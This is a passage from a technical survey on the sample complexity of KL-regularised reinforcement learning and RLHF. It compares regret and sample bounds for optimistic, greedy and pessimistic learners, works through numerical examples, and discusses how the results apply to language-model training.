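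This sum covers the actions the learner sampled, while regret depends on the probabilities it sampled them with. Bounding the difference with a standard inequality would add a term of order √T, so the regret bound would no longer be logarithmic. Ji and colleagues avoid this by grouping the possible runs by total uncertainty and applying a sharper inequality to each group.

The lower bound comes from the learner's limited data. After t rounds, it has about t/K observations of each action, so it can't reliably detect reward differences smaller than about √(K/t). If half the actions have rewards above or below a known reward by this amount, the learner will misjudge many of them and lose about K/(βt) in that round. Summing these losses from round K/β² to round T gives (K/β) · log(Tβ²/K), which Ji and colleagues simplify to (K/β) · log T.

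The hardest difference in rewards shrinks as t grows, but the problem stays fixed during a run. Ji and colleagues therefore draw the rewards from a continuous range, which contains hard cases at every scale. The standard construction for ordinary bandits, in which a single action might be better than the learner expects, would not have given the factor K, because a strong penalty keeps that action's probability near 1/K and misjudging it therefore causes little loss.

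The two regimes meet where K/β equals √(KT), which is at β = √(K/T). A learner that divides its trials equally still has an error of about √(K/T) for each action after T rounds. If β is smaller than this, the error never becomes small enough for the curvature to help.

Simulations by Ji and colleagues show the same change. They ran KL-UCB for a million rounds with four actions and a range of reward gaps, and recorded the largest regret over all the gaps. Without a penalty, this regret grew like √t after the first 100 rounds. With a penalty, its growth gradually slowed, more so for larger β.

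### Ten actions and a million rounds

When K = 10, T = 1,000,000 and β = 0.1, the value of 1/β is 10, well below √(T/K) ≈ 316, so the penalty is in the strong regime. The next table gives the values of the expressions for this case and for longer runs.

| Expression | T = 10⁶ | T = 10⁸ | T = 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(KT) | 3,160 | 31,600 | 316,000 |
| Lower bound, (K/β) · log T | 1,380 | 1,840 | 2,300 |
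| Lower bound before simplifying, (K/β) · log(Tβ²/K) | 690 | 1,150 | 1,610 |
| Upper bound, (K/β) · log²T | 19,100 | 33,900 | 53,000 |

At a million rounds, the logarithmic upper bound is six times √(KT), and it becomes the smaller of the two only after about 120 million rounds. The expressions omit constants, so none of these numbers is an estimate of actual regret. With the constants from the proof and δ = 0.05, the logarithmic bound at a million rounds is about 1.7 million. That is too large to be informative, because KL-UCB can lose at most 1 per round while its estimates are optimistic. The √(KT) bound also holds for KL-UCB at any β, and with its constants it is about 139,000. With constants included, the logarithmic bound becomes the smaller one after roughly 400 million rounds.

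The proven bounds are conservative, so the algorithm may do much better than they guarantee. In this example, though, the theory doesn't establish that a penalty reduces losses during learning within a million rounds.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that their result fits the efficiency of language-model training, where models improve substantially with only tens of thousands of samples. This efficiency is weak evidence for their result. With 50,000 rounds, the regimes meet at β = 0.014 for 10 actions and at β = 0.14 for 1,000 actions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, many of the penalties that developers use would then fall in the weak regime. A pretrained model's existing abilities are a simpler explanation for the efficiency.

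### Greedy sampling

Computing a bonus is easy with ten actions but very hard with a neural network, because it requires searching for pairs of reward functions that fit the data but assign different rewards to a given response. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner can omit the bonus and still have logarithmic regret.

In each round, their algorithm samples one response from its current policy and one from the reference, and collects a judgement of which is better. It then fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to all the comparisons so far. The next policy is the one that maximises the estimated reward minus the KL penalty. They call this greedy sampling because it treats the estimated rewards as if they were correct.

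A greedy learner with a KL penalty still explores because its optimal policy gives some probability to every response the reference can produce. If all estimated rewards lie between 0 and 1, each response keeps at least exp(−1/β) times its reference probability. An ordinary greedy learner, by contrast, puts all its probability on the response that currently looks best.

The price is an extra factor in the regret bound, which becomes

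(1/β) · exp(2/β) · d · log(N·T/δ).

Without optimism, the learner may underestimate the reward of some responses, and its own policy may rarely sample them. The proof can then use only the fact that the probabilities two penalised optima assign to any response differ by at most a factor of exp(2/β).

| β | exp(2/β) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 485 million |
| 0.02 | 3 × 10⁴³ |

At β = 0.1, the bound for a run of a million rounds exceeds a million, so it guarantees nothing. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. In their test on a problem with six actions at β = 1, regret grew at similar rates for greedy and optimistic learners and was slightly higher for the greedy learner. Their other tests of greedy sampling used β = 1/2 and 1/3, so they don't show what happens under a weak penalty.

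A greedy learner can incur real losses when it observes rewards directly and samples only from its own policy. Suppose A's reward is known to be 0.5, users like B 90% of the time, and the reference is uniform. B has a 10% chance of failing on its first trial, which would leave its estimated reward at 0. If that happens, the learner tries B again after about 150 rounds on average at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, the average wait is about 5 × 10²¹ rounds, and the learner loses 0.4 in each. KL-UCB would soon try B again because of B's large bonus. The algorithm of Wu and colleagues is less exposed to this failure because its second response always comes from the reference.

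Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, analyse greedy sampling with direct rewards and remove the eluder dimension from the bound, which becomes

(1/β) · exp(2/β) · log T · log(N·T/δ).

The proof applies the limit on probability ratios to every earlier policy as well as the current one. All the past data then count as evidence about the current policy's responses. This introduces a factor of exp(2/β) into the bound on losses, but the bound no longer depends on how surprising a new response could be.

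The bound for greedy sampling is better than the bound for KL-UCB when exp(2/β) · log T is smaller than the eluder dimension. Over a million rounds, the eluder dimension must exceed about 100 at β = 1, and 6.7 billion at β = 0.1. Greedy sampling therefore has the better guarantee when the penalty is strong and the reward functions are complicated.

Wang and colleagues also compared the two algorithms in a simulation with three prompts, three actions and five candidate reward functions. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had much lower regret under strong and moderate penalties, while KL-UCB did better under weak ones. Greedy sampling's advantage under strong penalties is larger than theory would suggest, because a class of five functions can't have a high eluder dimension. A bonus larger than necessary may waste trials when the policy already explores enough.

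### When no candidate reward is correct

All these bounds for general rewards assume that one of the candidate functions is exactly right. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. It measures the mismatch by ζ, the largest error that the best candidate makes on any prompt and response, and proves a regret bound for an optimistic algorithm. The bound has extra terms that depend on ζ, and the algorithm must be given ζ in advance to set its bonuses.

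Such terms matter because, by the loss formula, even a learner that has found the best candidate can lose up to ζ²/(2β) in every round, however much data it collects. With ζ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, that is 0.0005 per round, or 500 over a million rounds. The total loss grows in proportion to T, so in a long enough run it exceeds any logarithmic term.

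## How do the sample costs change with fixed data or many-step tasks?

The learners in the last two sections could choose which responses to try next. A developer with only a file of past responses and their ratings can't, so no later trial will correct an overestimate. In many-step tasks, the learner must also learn where each action leads. Suboptimality still means the shortfall in penalised value, and the bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors.

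### Pessimism

Suppose the reference policy gives response A 99% of the time and response B 1% of the time. Users like A half the time and B 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a liked response and 0 otherwise. A dataset of 100 responses has a 37% chance of containing exactly one B. In a fifth of those cases, the user liked it, so B's average reward in the data is 1. At β = 0.1, a learner that treats the average rewards as exact gives B a probability of 60%, while the true penalised optimum gives it 0.05%. The learner's policy scores 0.39 below that optimum on the penalised objective.

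Pessimism guards against this by lowering each estimate, and lowering it most where data are thin. It is the reverse of the optimism in KL-UCB. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, use a simple version for S prompts with A possible responses each. A response that appears N times in the data gets the estimate

average reward − √( 4·log(2SA/δ) / N ),

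where δ is the allowed chance of failure. A response with no data gets an average of 0 and a deduction of 1. The learner then computes the penalised optimum for these lowered rewards.

With δ = 0.05, the deduction in the example is 0.42 for A and 4.2 for B. The learner almost never gives B, and its loss falls to 0.00005. If users always liked B, however, the optimum would give B 60% of the time and the cautious learner would lose 0.09. The same file is consistent with both cases.

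The loss formula for one-step problems shows why underestimates are safer. It averages the squared reward error over a policy somewhere between the learner's and the optimal one. If every error is an underestimate, moving from π* toward the learner's policy shifts probability away from the responses with the largest errors. The average squared error is therefore greatest under π* itself. Zhao and colleagues used this in their 2025 paper on fixed data to prove that

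J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π*[ (r̂ − r)² ] / β.

The data therefore have to be informative only about the responses that π* gives.

### Covering only the penalised optimum

Single-policy concentrability expresses this requirement as a number. When the reference policy collected the data, the coefficient is

C = max over x and y of π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x).

In the example, C is about 1.01 if B is bad and 60 if B is excellent. A stricter condition, all-policy concentrability, requires the data to cover every policy the learner might consider.

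For rewards between 0 and 1, C can't exceed exp(1/β), the limit given in the first section. The formula for the optimum gives π*/π_ref = exp(r/β)/Z. The numerator is at most exp(1/β), and Z is at least 1 because it is an average of exp(r/β), which is never below 1. This guarantees some coverage, but the guarantee is weak when β is small. At β = 0.02, the limit is about 5 × 10²¹.

Zhao and colleagues also use a second measure, D*², which allows for rewards that share features. It averages coverage over the responses that π* gives, whereas the two-stage algorithm's coverage coefficient, D², depends on the response that the reference covers worst. In the first section's three-response example at β = 0.5, D² is 10 and D*² is 5.2. Adding a worthless response with a reference probability of one in a million would raise D² to a million but D*² only to 5.6.

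With pessimism, about D*² · log N/(βε) samples are enough when ε is small, where N measures the number of candidate reward functions. Zhao and colleagues also prove that, for any C between 2 and exp(1/(4β)), some problems with a coefficient of at most C require at least

C · log N · min( 1/(βε), 1/ε² )

samples. They conclude that single-policy concentrability is both necessary and sufficient for the 1/ε rate. The upper and lower bounds use different measures of coverage, so they don't match exactly.

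Since C is always finite in this setting, the lower bound matters mainly because C multiplies the total number of samples needed. In two-stage sampling, poor coverage only added a number of samples that did not grow as ε shrank. A learner with fixed data can't collect a second batch from a better policy. For β = 0.1, ε = 0.001 and C = 12, ignoring log N, the bound is 120,000 samples, compared with 10,000 for the second stage.

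Zhao and colleagues tested the theory on small bandit problems and on images of handwritten digits. In the hardest two-action problems, the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/n. On the digits, they compared a uniform reference with one that gave half its probability to a single answer and spread the other half evenly over all the answers. The loss differed considerably between the two references, but the difference disappeared as the dataset grew.

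The same paper proves that a chi-squared penalty removes the coverage factor and the need for pessimism. That penalty is strong enough to keep both the learned policy and its target near the data. The target also differs from the KL optimum, so this result doesn't mean that a chi-squared penalty finds the KL optimum with fewer samples.

### Sharp bounds for unrelated rewards

Ji and colleagues removed most of the remaining gap for the case where each response's reward is unrelated to the others. For S prompts and A responses, the necessary and sufficient number of samples is about

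SAC / (ε · max(ε, β)).

With 10 prompts, 10 responses, C = 3, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this is 300,000 samples, while the ordinary 1/ε² rate would give 3 million. Applied to this case, the 2025 upper bound was larger by a factor of SA, which is 100 here.

The hardest problems differ between the two regimes. Under a strong penalty, the optimum gives many responses a substantial probability, so the learner has to estimate all their rewards and small errors add up. Under a weak penalty, the hardest problems have several responses tied for best. A learner maximising only reward could pick any one of them, but the KL optimum divides its probability among them all in proportion to the reference. If the reference is uniform and a third of the responses are tied for best, C is only about 3, yet the learner must still separate good from bad among all A responses. Earlier lower bounds used problems with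 a single best response, where C grows with A, and so missed a factor of √A in the loss.

Greedy sampling can reach the 1/ε rate without pessimism, but Wu and colleagues' bound for it contains the exponential factor in 1/β described earlier, even when the true coverage is good.

### Why forward KL needed another proof

Zhao and colleagues' 2026 result for the forward-KL penalty also uses pessimism, but their argument for reverse KL does not work for it. With forward KL, the loss formula weights each error by π/π_ref and subtracts a weighted average. The formula's value can rise or fall from π* to the learner's policy, depending on how the errors are skewed around that average, even when every error is an underestimate. The largest value may therefore occur at a policy that the data don't cover.

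Zhao and colleagues found a route that avoids these in-between policies by bounding the loss in terms of itself. For each response, let g = r − r̂ be the underestimate and let y = 1 − π̂/π*. Write L for the loss on the forward-KL objective. Then

The quantity L = β · Σ π_ref · φ(y), where φ(y) = −y − log(1 − y), satisfies L ≤ Σ π* · g · y.

The inequality holds because π̂ is the best policy for the lowered rewards. A standard result, the Fenchel–Young inequality, implies that zy ≤ φ(y) + z²/2 for any z ≥ 0. Setting z = 2π*g/(βπ_ref) turns the inequality for L into

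2L ≤ L + β · Σ π_ref · z²/2.

Subtracting L from both sides leaves

L ≤ (2/β) · Σ π_ref · (π*/π_ref)² · g².

Pessimism is essential here because it makes g, and therefore z, non-negative. The bound has no separate dependence on the smallest reference probability.

The number of samples is now about C²SA/(βε), so it grows with the square of the coverage ratio C. The lower bound is SA/(βε), but the hard problems used to prove it have a uniform reference policy, for which C is close to a constant. Nobody has shown whether the number of samples must grow with C² under a forward-KL penalty when coverage is poor. The best earlier upper bound, by Aminian and colleagues in 2025, was proportional to 1/ε².

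### Many steps with a simulator

In his November 2026 paper on many-step tasks, Liu isolates how many samples are needed to learn the dynamics. The learner knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities. It can query a simulator with any state and action to get a random next state. It queries each of the K state-action pairs equally often, builds a model from the observed frequencies and computes that model's penalised optimum exactly.

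This simple method needs about

KH³ / (ε · max(ε, β))

samples, plus about KH to make the first estimates usable. No algorithm can manage with substantially fewer, even one that chooses each query after seeing earlier answers, provided that ε is below a constant times the smaller of H and H²/β. The reference policy doesn't appear in the formula, because a simulator supplies data on rare actions as easily as on common ones.

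With K = 1,000, H = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, KH³ is 10⁹. The formula then gives 10⁹/(0.01 × 0.1) = 10¹² samples, while the ordinary rate, KH³/ε², gives 10¹³. The penalty reduces the number of samples by a factor of β/ε, which is ten here.

The penalty no longer reduces the number of samples needed when ε is larger than β. Rewards of up to 1 per step can add up to 100 here, so an ε of 0.01 is one part in 10,000. With β = 0.1 and ε = 1, learning would take about 10⁹ samples with or without the penalty. However, a β of 0.1 is very weak for this task, because the optimal policy depends on total future reward divided by β. With β = 10 and ε = 1, the penalty again reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of ten.

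### From H⁴ to H³

N is now the number of samples per pair. The error in the estimate of Q*, the value of an action, is at most about √(H³/N). The one-step loss formula bounds the loss in any single state by about the square of this error divided by β, or H³/(βN). A path lasts about H steps, so adding up the worst case at every step gives a total loss of at most about H⁴/(βN).

That sum is too high because the errors at successive steps are linked. The error in an action's value is the new error from that action's own transition probabilities plus the expected error in the next state's value. A large error early in a path therefore consists mostly of expected later errors, which the step-by-step sum counts again.

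Liu instead follows the forecast of the total error along one path. The forecast changes when the policy picks an action, and again when the environment picks the next state. Each change averages zero given everything before it, so the forecast is a martingale and its changes are uncorrelated. Their variances therefore add up to the variance of the total. The total squared error along a path is only of order H³/N, apart from terms that shrink faster. The variances that matter for the loss, those caused by the choice of action, therefore sum to about H³/N over the path, and the loss is about H³/(βN).

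In the example, 10¹² samples means N = 10⁹ per pair. H³/N is then 0.001, and dividing by β gives the target loss of 0.01. With the same number of samples, the step-by-step argument would guarantee only a loss of 1. Under that argument, reaching 0.01 would require 10¹⁴ samples, ten times as many as the ordinary rate requires, so the penalty would seem to save no samples.

The lower bound shows that H³ is unavoidable in general. In its hard problem, the learner first chooses between two actions, each leading to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step until the process leaves it. The chance of leaving is about 1/H per step, slightly smaller for one state than the other. With N samples, a learner can't reliably detect a difference in these chances smaller than about 1/√(HN). Such a difference changes the action's value by about H² times as much, or √(H³/N), because the process stays in the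 state for about H steps and the same estimation error counts at each one. The one-step loss formula then gives H³/(βN).

### Liu's simulations

Liu ran this two-action problem with H = 40, four values of β, and N samples per pair, with N ranging from 100 to 30 million. The worst loss fell like 1/√N until N reached about H³/β², and like 1/N after that. It stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the smaller of √(H³/N) and H³/(βN).

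A second simulation kept β = 1 and varied H from 20 to 320. After correcting for the number of samples, the loss grew as H^3.02, close to the theoretical H³ and well below H⁴. Liu then replaced each repeating state with a chain of distinct states that had the same transition probabilities. The growth dropped to about H^2.06, which is good evidence that repeated visits cause the extra factor of H.

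The worst-case H³/β scale comes from problems designed to be hard. On small random problems, the loss was several orders of magnitude lower. Sampling more often at noisy transitions that the optimal policy keeps revisiting reduced the loss further, by a factor of up to 2.57 compared with equal sampling. The best allocation depends on the unknown dynamics, so a learner would have to estimate it first.

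### Looser bounds for other ways of collecting data

In earlier results for simulators, the sample cost grew faster with the horizon. Lan (2021), in *Policy Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a 1/ε rate for strongly convex penalties. Jia and Lan (2026), in *Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning*, proved one with a factor of H⁵, as well as the ordinary rate, H³/ε², for merely convex penalties.

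An online learner has no simulator, so it must reach a state before learning about it. Tiapkin and colleagues used an algorithm that first explores broadly and then plans with the collected data. For S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, their bound is H⁸S⁴A/ε episodes when the aim is entropy alone. With rewards added, they state a 1/(βε) rate without explicit powers of H. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023), by much the same team, reduced the bound to H⁵S²A/(βε) for a KL penalty toward a policy that imitates demonstrations. Tiapkin and colleagues conjectured that H²SA/(βε) episodes suffice under entropy regularisation. Each episode has H steps, so this would match Liu's H³ when counted in steps.

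*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) analyses Q-learning on fixed data. Q-learning reads recorded transitions one at a time, and each time moves its estimate for the action taken partway toward the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state. The paper's version computes that value with the KL-penalised formula instead of taking the maximum over actions.

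Without pessimism, their bound contains a factor of exp(H(H+1)/β), because the proof has to allow for the learner's policy and the optimal one differing by an exponential ratio at every step, and these ratios multiply. With H = 10 and β = 1, the factor is about 6 × 10⁴⁷. Making β proportional to H² would keep the factor bounded as H grows, but such a strong penalty may leave the policy little room to move away from the reference.

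The pessimistic version subtracts an amount that shrinks as the number of visits grows, and it never lowers an existing estimate. Its estimates stay below the true values, so errors can be measured directly along the optimal policy's paths in the proof. This removes the exponential factor, and the bound becomes H⁷SAC/(βε) transitions.

The table shows how small ε must be for each 1/ε bound to be lower than the corresponding 1/ε² bound, assuming 100 states, 10 actions, H = 100 and β = 0.1.

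| Data and source | Fast bound | Better than the 1/ε² bound when ε is below |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, Liu | KH³/(βε) | 0.1 |
| Simulator, step-by-step argument | KH⁴/(βε) | 0.001 |
| Simulator, Jia and Lan | KH⁵/(βε) | 0.00001 |
| Online, *Demonstration-Regularized RL* | H⁵S²A/(βε) | 10⁻⁷ |
| Fixed data, Hao and colleagues | H⁷SAC/(βε) | 10⁻⁸ |

The last row is only a rough guide. It compares Hao and colleagues' bound with H⁴SC/ε² for Q-learning without a penalty, and they caution that the two bounds are for different objectives with different optimal policies. The table still shows that a 1/ε rate may offer no advantage at realistic accuracy if the other factors are large.

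### Fixed data over many steps

*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) later narrowed the gap for fixed data. It proves that some problems require at least about KCH³/(ε · max(ε, β)) samples, where C now compares how often the optimal policy and the data visit each state-action pair. A pessimistic method needs only about this many samples when β is at least 1.4H and the choice of which pairs to sample doesn't depend on the unknown dynamics. A penalty this strong keeps every action within about twice its reference probability. For weaker penalties, the guarantee has H⁴ instead of H³ unless the dataset is already large.

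Data from the reference policy itself may cover the optimum badly. If transitions are deterministic and the number of steps is fixed, the optimum makes no path more than exp(H/β) times as likely as the reference does. Random transitions remove this limit, because small changes at many steps can make a rare region much easier to reach. Liu proves a weaker guarantee that if the optimum produces some event with probability p, the reference produces it with probability at least

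exp(−2.75H/β) · p^(1 + 6H/β).

At β = 6H, this bound allows an event with a probability of 1% under the optimum to have a probability as low as 0.006% under the reference.

The method that worked with a simulator can fail on such data. In Liu's example, one common action leads to a good state three times in four, and each of many rare actions does so half the time. The data contain each rare action about once. Many rare actions succeed on their only trial, so a learner that uses the observed frequencies as probabilities gives those actions a 100% chance of success. If β is small, the learner puts at least half its probability on rare actions and loses at least about 9% of the largest possible value.

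Pessimism prevents this failure, but it didn't always help in Liu's simulations. On a family of problems at β = 8H, the method that used the observed frequencies without adjustment lost less than both pessimistic versions. The theoretical constants are also so large that, at the simulated sample sizes, the guaranteed performance was worse than that of the reference policy.

### Assumptions that language models don't meet

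The many-step results assume there are few enough states and actions for the learner to collect data on every pair. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a prompt already has 10¹⁰ possible two-token continuations. The one-step results for general reward functions don't need this assumption, but they assume that one of the candidate functions is exactly right. Their pessimistic algorithm also requires a measure of how uncertain the reward is for every response. Zhao and colleagues can calculate this for simple models, but they suggest heuristics for neural networks.

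Text generation also lacks the difficulty measured in Liu's simulator results, because adding a token to a prompt has a known, certain outcome and leaves no transition probabilities to estimate. Each token makes the text longer, so no state recurs within a response, which removes the repeated visits behind H³. The unknown part is usually the reward, which is treated as known in Liu's simulator analysis. Language-model training also often gives one reward at the end instead of up to 1 at every step. If that reward lies between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can make a response at most exp(1/β) times as likely as it is under the reference policy, however long the response is.

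The fixed-data bounds for one-step problems assume that every response in the dataset came from the reference policy. A dataset of ratings for another model's responses would need its own coverage condition. The pessimistic one-step algorithms and Liu's simulator method compute the exact optimum of the penalised objective under their estimates, whereas PPO and GRPO approach it by gradient steps and may stop far from it.

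Models that call tools or hold conversations are closer to Liu's setting, because an interpreter or a user can respond in ways the model can't predict. The state still includes the whole conversation, so a learner would rarely see the same state twice and would have to generalise from similar ones, a case that none of these many-step bounds covers.

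## Does the penalty also speed up learning of the reward itself?

A KL penalty does not by itself reduce the number of samples needed to find a policy whose reward, measured without the penalty, is close to the best possible. The fast 1/(βε) rates apply to the penalised objective, and a policy can nearly maximise that objective while earning far less reward than is possible. The faster rates carry over to the reward itself when the reference policy already resembles a good policy.

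### Near-optimal without any data

Under a strong penalty, the reference policy is already close to the penalised optimum. To see how close, note that the reference is what a learner would output if it estimated every reward as zero. The one-step loss formula then gives its shortfall as Var(r)/(2β), where the variance is taken under some policy between the reference and the optimum. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, so

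J(π*) − J(π_ref) ≤ 1/(8β).

At β = 12.5, a learner that has seen no data can output the reference policy and be within 0.01 of the optimum of the regularised objective. Its reward without the penalty may still be poor, as in the three-response example at β = 10.

The same problem affects regret. Suppose one of ten actions has a reward of 0.6, the other nine have 0.5, and the reference is uniform. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the penalty chooses the best action only 23% of the time. It has zero penalised regret by definition, but it loses about 0.077 in plain reward every round, or 77,000 over a million rounds. With K actions and T rounds, an ordinary bandit algorithm's plain regret would be on the order of √(KT), or about 3,200 here. Ji and colleagues warned about this mismatch between penalised and plain regret.

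### Converting back to plain reward

How much plain reward can the penalised optimum give up? Let a* be the action with the highest reward. A policy that always chooses a* has a KL divergence of log(1/π_ref(a*)) from the reference, so its penalised value is r(a*) − β · log(1/π_ref(a*)). The penalised optimum's value is at least this high. Its plain reward is at least as high as its penalised value, because KL is never negative. Therefore

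r(a*) − E_π*[r] ≤ β · log(1/π_ref(a*)).

If a learned policy also falls short of the penalised optimum by ε₁, its plain reward is at most ε₁ + β · log(1/π_ref(a*)) below the best achievable reward.

To guarantee a plain shortfall of at most ε, we can allow ε/2 for each term. Let L = log(1/π_ref(a*)). Then β = ε/(2L) and ε₁ = ε/2, so the fast rate 1/(βε₁) becomes 4L/ε². The second factor of 1/ε returns because β has to shrink along with ε. Liu makes the same point for many-step tasks with a uniform reference, where the gap is at most βH · log A for A actions. Setting β to about ε/(H · log A) gives the ordinary number of samples, KH³/ε².

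Choosing a better β can't in general avoid the 1/ε² lower bound on samples for plain reward. The bound applies to every algorithm, including those that use a penalty, because a penalty doesn't make each observation more informative.

The table applies the formula to a best response that the reference rarely produces.

| Reference probability of a* | Largest possible gap at β = 0.02 | β that guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 | Average draws from the reference to see a* |
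|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.0043 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.0014 | 1,000 |
| One in a million | 0.28 | 0.00072 | 1 million |
| One in a trillion | 0.55 | 0.00036 | 1 trillion |

From the first row to the last, β has to fall only twelvefold, while the waiting time grows by a factor of 100 billion. Even when β is small enough for the optimal policy to use a rare response, the learner still has to find that response.

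The gap can be close to its limit. Suppose the one-in-a-million response has a reward of 1 and every other response has a reward of 0.724. At β = 0.02, the optimal policy gives the best response a probability of only about one half, and its expected reward is 0.14 below the maximum. If the other responses have a reward of 0.5 instead, the loss is below 0.00001, because the difference in reward is large enough to overcome the penalty.

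For text, a* can stand for a group of equally good responses, and π_ref(a*) for their total probability. If the reference model answers a mathematics problem correctly 10% of the time, L is log 10, even though each individual correct response is extremely unlikely.

### Smoother optimisation and averaged errors

A penalty can still make plain reward easier to optimise. Without one, a planning algorithm values each state by its best action, and a tiny change in the estimates can switch which action is best. With a KL penalty, the algorithm instead values the state by β · log Z from the first section, with estimated action values in place of the rewards. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) calls this kind of function a smoothed max operator. It is never above the true maximum and at most β · log(1/π_ref(a*)) below it, the same gap as before.

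Geist and colleagues developed a general theory of such regularised problems in 2019. *A Convergence Result for Regularized Actor-Critic Methods* (2019) recounts their proof that the regularised value updates still shrink errors by a factor of γ per round, so the standard methods still converge. In 2022, Cen and colleagues proved fast convergence for a policy-gradient method with entropy regularisation. Liu cites both as evidence that regularisation speeds up planning, or computing a good policy from a known model. Faster planning saves computation but doesn't reduce the number of observations needed to learn the model.

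Another benefit comes from penalising distance from the previous policy instead of a fixed reference. Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, showed that this implicitly averages the value estimates from all rounds. Each round multiplies the previous policy by exp(q_k/β), where q_k is that round's value estimate, so after k rounds

π_k ∝ π_0 · exp( (q_1 + q_2 + … + q_k)/β ).

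If each estimate has an independent error of typical size 0.1, the average of 100 estimates has an error of about 0.01. An unpenalised method would choose its next policy using only the latest estimate. Vieillard and colleagues' bound on the final loss contains this averaged error and grows linearly with the horizon rather than quadratically. The penalty disappears as training converges, because successive policies become more alike. *Geometric Value Iteration* (Kitamura, Zhu and Matsubara, 2021) uses this to show that the process can reach the optimum of the unpenalised problem.

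In practice, the errors may not be independent, because each new value network usually starts from the previous one and trains on much of the same data. *StaQ* (2025) computed the exact errors in simple environments to test whether averaging still helps. As training went on, the weighted average of recent errors fell below the latest error. This supports the theory but doesn't show how large the benefit is in complex tasks.

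*KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Kozuno, Yang and colleagues, 2022) analyses how averaging affects sample complexity when learning from a simulator. The method combines a KL penalty toward the previous policy with an entropy bonus. For K state-action pairs, horizon H and error ε, it needs about KH³/ε² samples, which matches the lower bound for plain reward up to logarithmic factors. Ordinary Q-learning needs about KH⁴/ε² samples to learn accurate values, which is 100 times as many at H = 100. But several methods without a penalty also reach KH³/ε².

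Their analysis takes both the KL penalty and the entropy bonus to zero while holding the ratio between them fixed. The policy then picks the action with the highest weighted sum of past estimates, with older estimates counting less. This limit removes the curvature that produces the 1/ε rate and leaves only the averaging of estimates. Increasing the KL term's share gives older estimates more weight and reduces the effect of sampling errors, while the entropy term reduces the weight on early estimates and helps the method converge in fewer rounds. Their guarantee for the final policy holds only when ε is at most 1/H.

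### A reference learned from an expert

The conversion back to 1/ε² came from comparing the learner with a policy that always chooses a*. If the reference resembles a good policy, a better comparison is available. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* uses an expert policy π_E whose plain reward is within ε_E of the best, and takes as its reference a policy trained to imitate the expert. The same derivation then gives

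plain shortfall ≤ ε_E + ε₁ + β · KL(π_E‖π_ref).

If the KL divergence between expert and imitator is 0.01, β can be 100 times as large as ε₁ while adding only another ε₁ to the shortfall in plain reward. The fast rate 1/(βε₁) is then 0.01/ε₁², so learning needs a hundredth as many samples as it would at the rate 1/ε₁².

The paper proves that this divergence falls roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, N. For S states and A actions, it is at most about SAH/N. Putting the matching β into the paper's fast rate of H⁵S²A/(βε) gives a total of about

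H⁶S³A² / (N · ε²)

episodes. Ten times as many demonstrations therefore reduce the number of episodes tenfold. For a fixed number of demonstrations the cost still grows as 1/ε², so the demonstrations improve the constant and not the rate.

This depends on the fast rate for the penalised objective. With an earlier algorithm that needed 1/ε² episodes whatever the value of β, a larger β would not reduce that number. A fast rate for the penalised objective can therefore also speed up learning for plain reward, if the reference is good enough to allow a large β.

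However, learning without demonstrations takes on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes, so the new bound is smaller only when the number of demonstrations, N, exceeds H³S²A. With 100 states, 10 actions and H = 100, that is 100 billion demonstrations. The true requirement may be much lower, since the horizon bounds for online learning are loose.

The expert also has to be nearly optimal, within ε/2 of the best plain reward. If it is perfect, or always takes the same action in each state, imitation alone can be enough. The paper makes this point for a related setting with human preferences, where the number of demonstrations it assumes would already be enough to train a near-optimal imitator in those cases. If the expert is slightly imperfect and chooses its actions with some randomness, imitation is only guaranteed to keep the shortfall to about √ε, so further learning can still improve the policy.

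For a language model with pass-or-fail rewards, the expert can be the reference policy with its wrong answers removed. The expert's KL divergence from the reference is log(1/A), where A is now the share of correct answers. This is 2.3 for a model that is right 10% of the time and 0.11 for one that is right 90% of the time. By this formula, β can be only less than half of ε₁ for the first model, but about nine times ε₁ for the second. The saving is therefore largest on problems the model already usually gets right.

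### The cost of finding good responses

A reference that is far from optimal can still help if it sometimes produces good responses. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) distinguish the number of responses someone has to rate from the number the model has to generate. They measure coverage by C, the largest factor by which the penalised optimum raises any response's probability relative to the reference.

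Online DPO, which collects ratings only for responses its current policy produces, can need at least about min(C, exp(1/β)) ratings when rewards lie between 0 and 1. XPO, which explores deliberately, needs about d²/ε² ratings when rewards depend on d features, even if coverage is poor. But nobody knows how to carry out XPO's updates efficiently.

Foster and colleagues prove that every algorithm in their framework needs more computation when coverage is poor. With enough features, an algorithm that rates only a small part of the possible responses must still generate at least about min(C, exp(1/(2β))) responses. In their hard problem, a single hidden response earns a high reward. An algorithm can either search through an enormous number of policies or keep sampling from the base model until that response appears.

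The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, uses more computation to reduce the number of ratings it needs. It first draws many pairs of responses from the base model and requests ratings only when a pair's features differ enough from those of pairs already rated. It then repeatedly fits a reward estimate, ignores the estimate where the rated pairs provide little information about it, and samples from the resulting policy by drawing responses from the base model and randomly accepting or rejecting each one.

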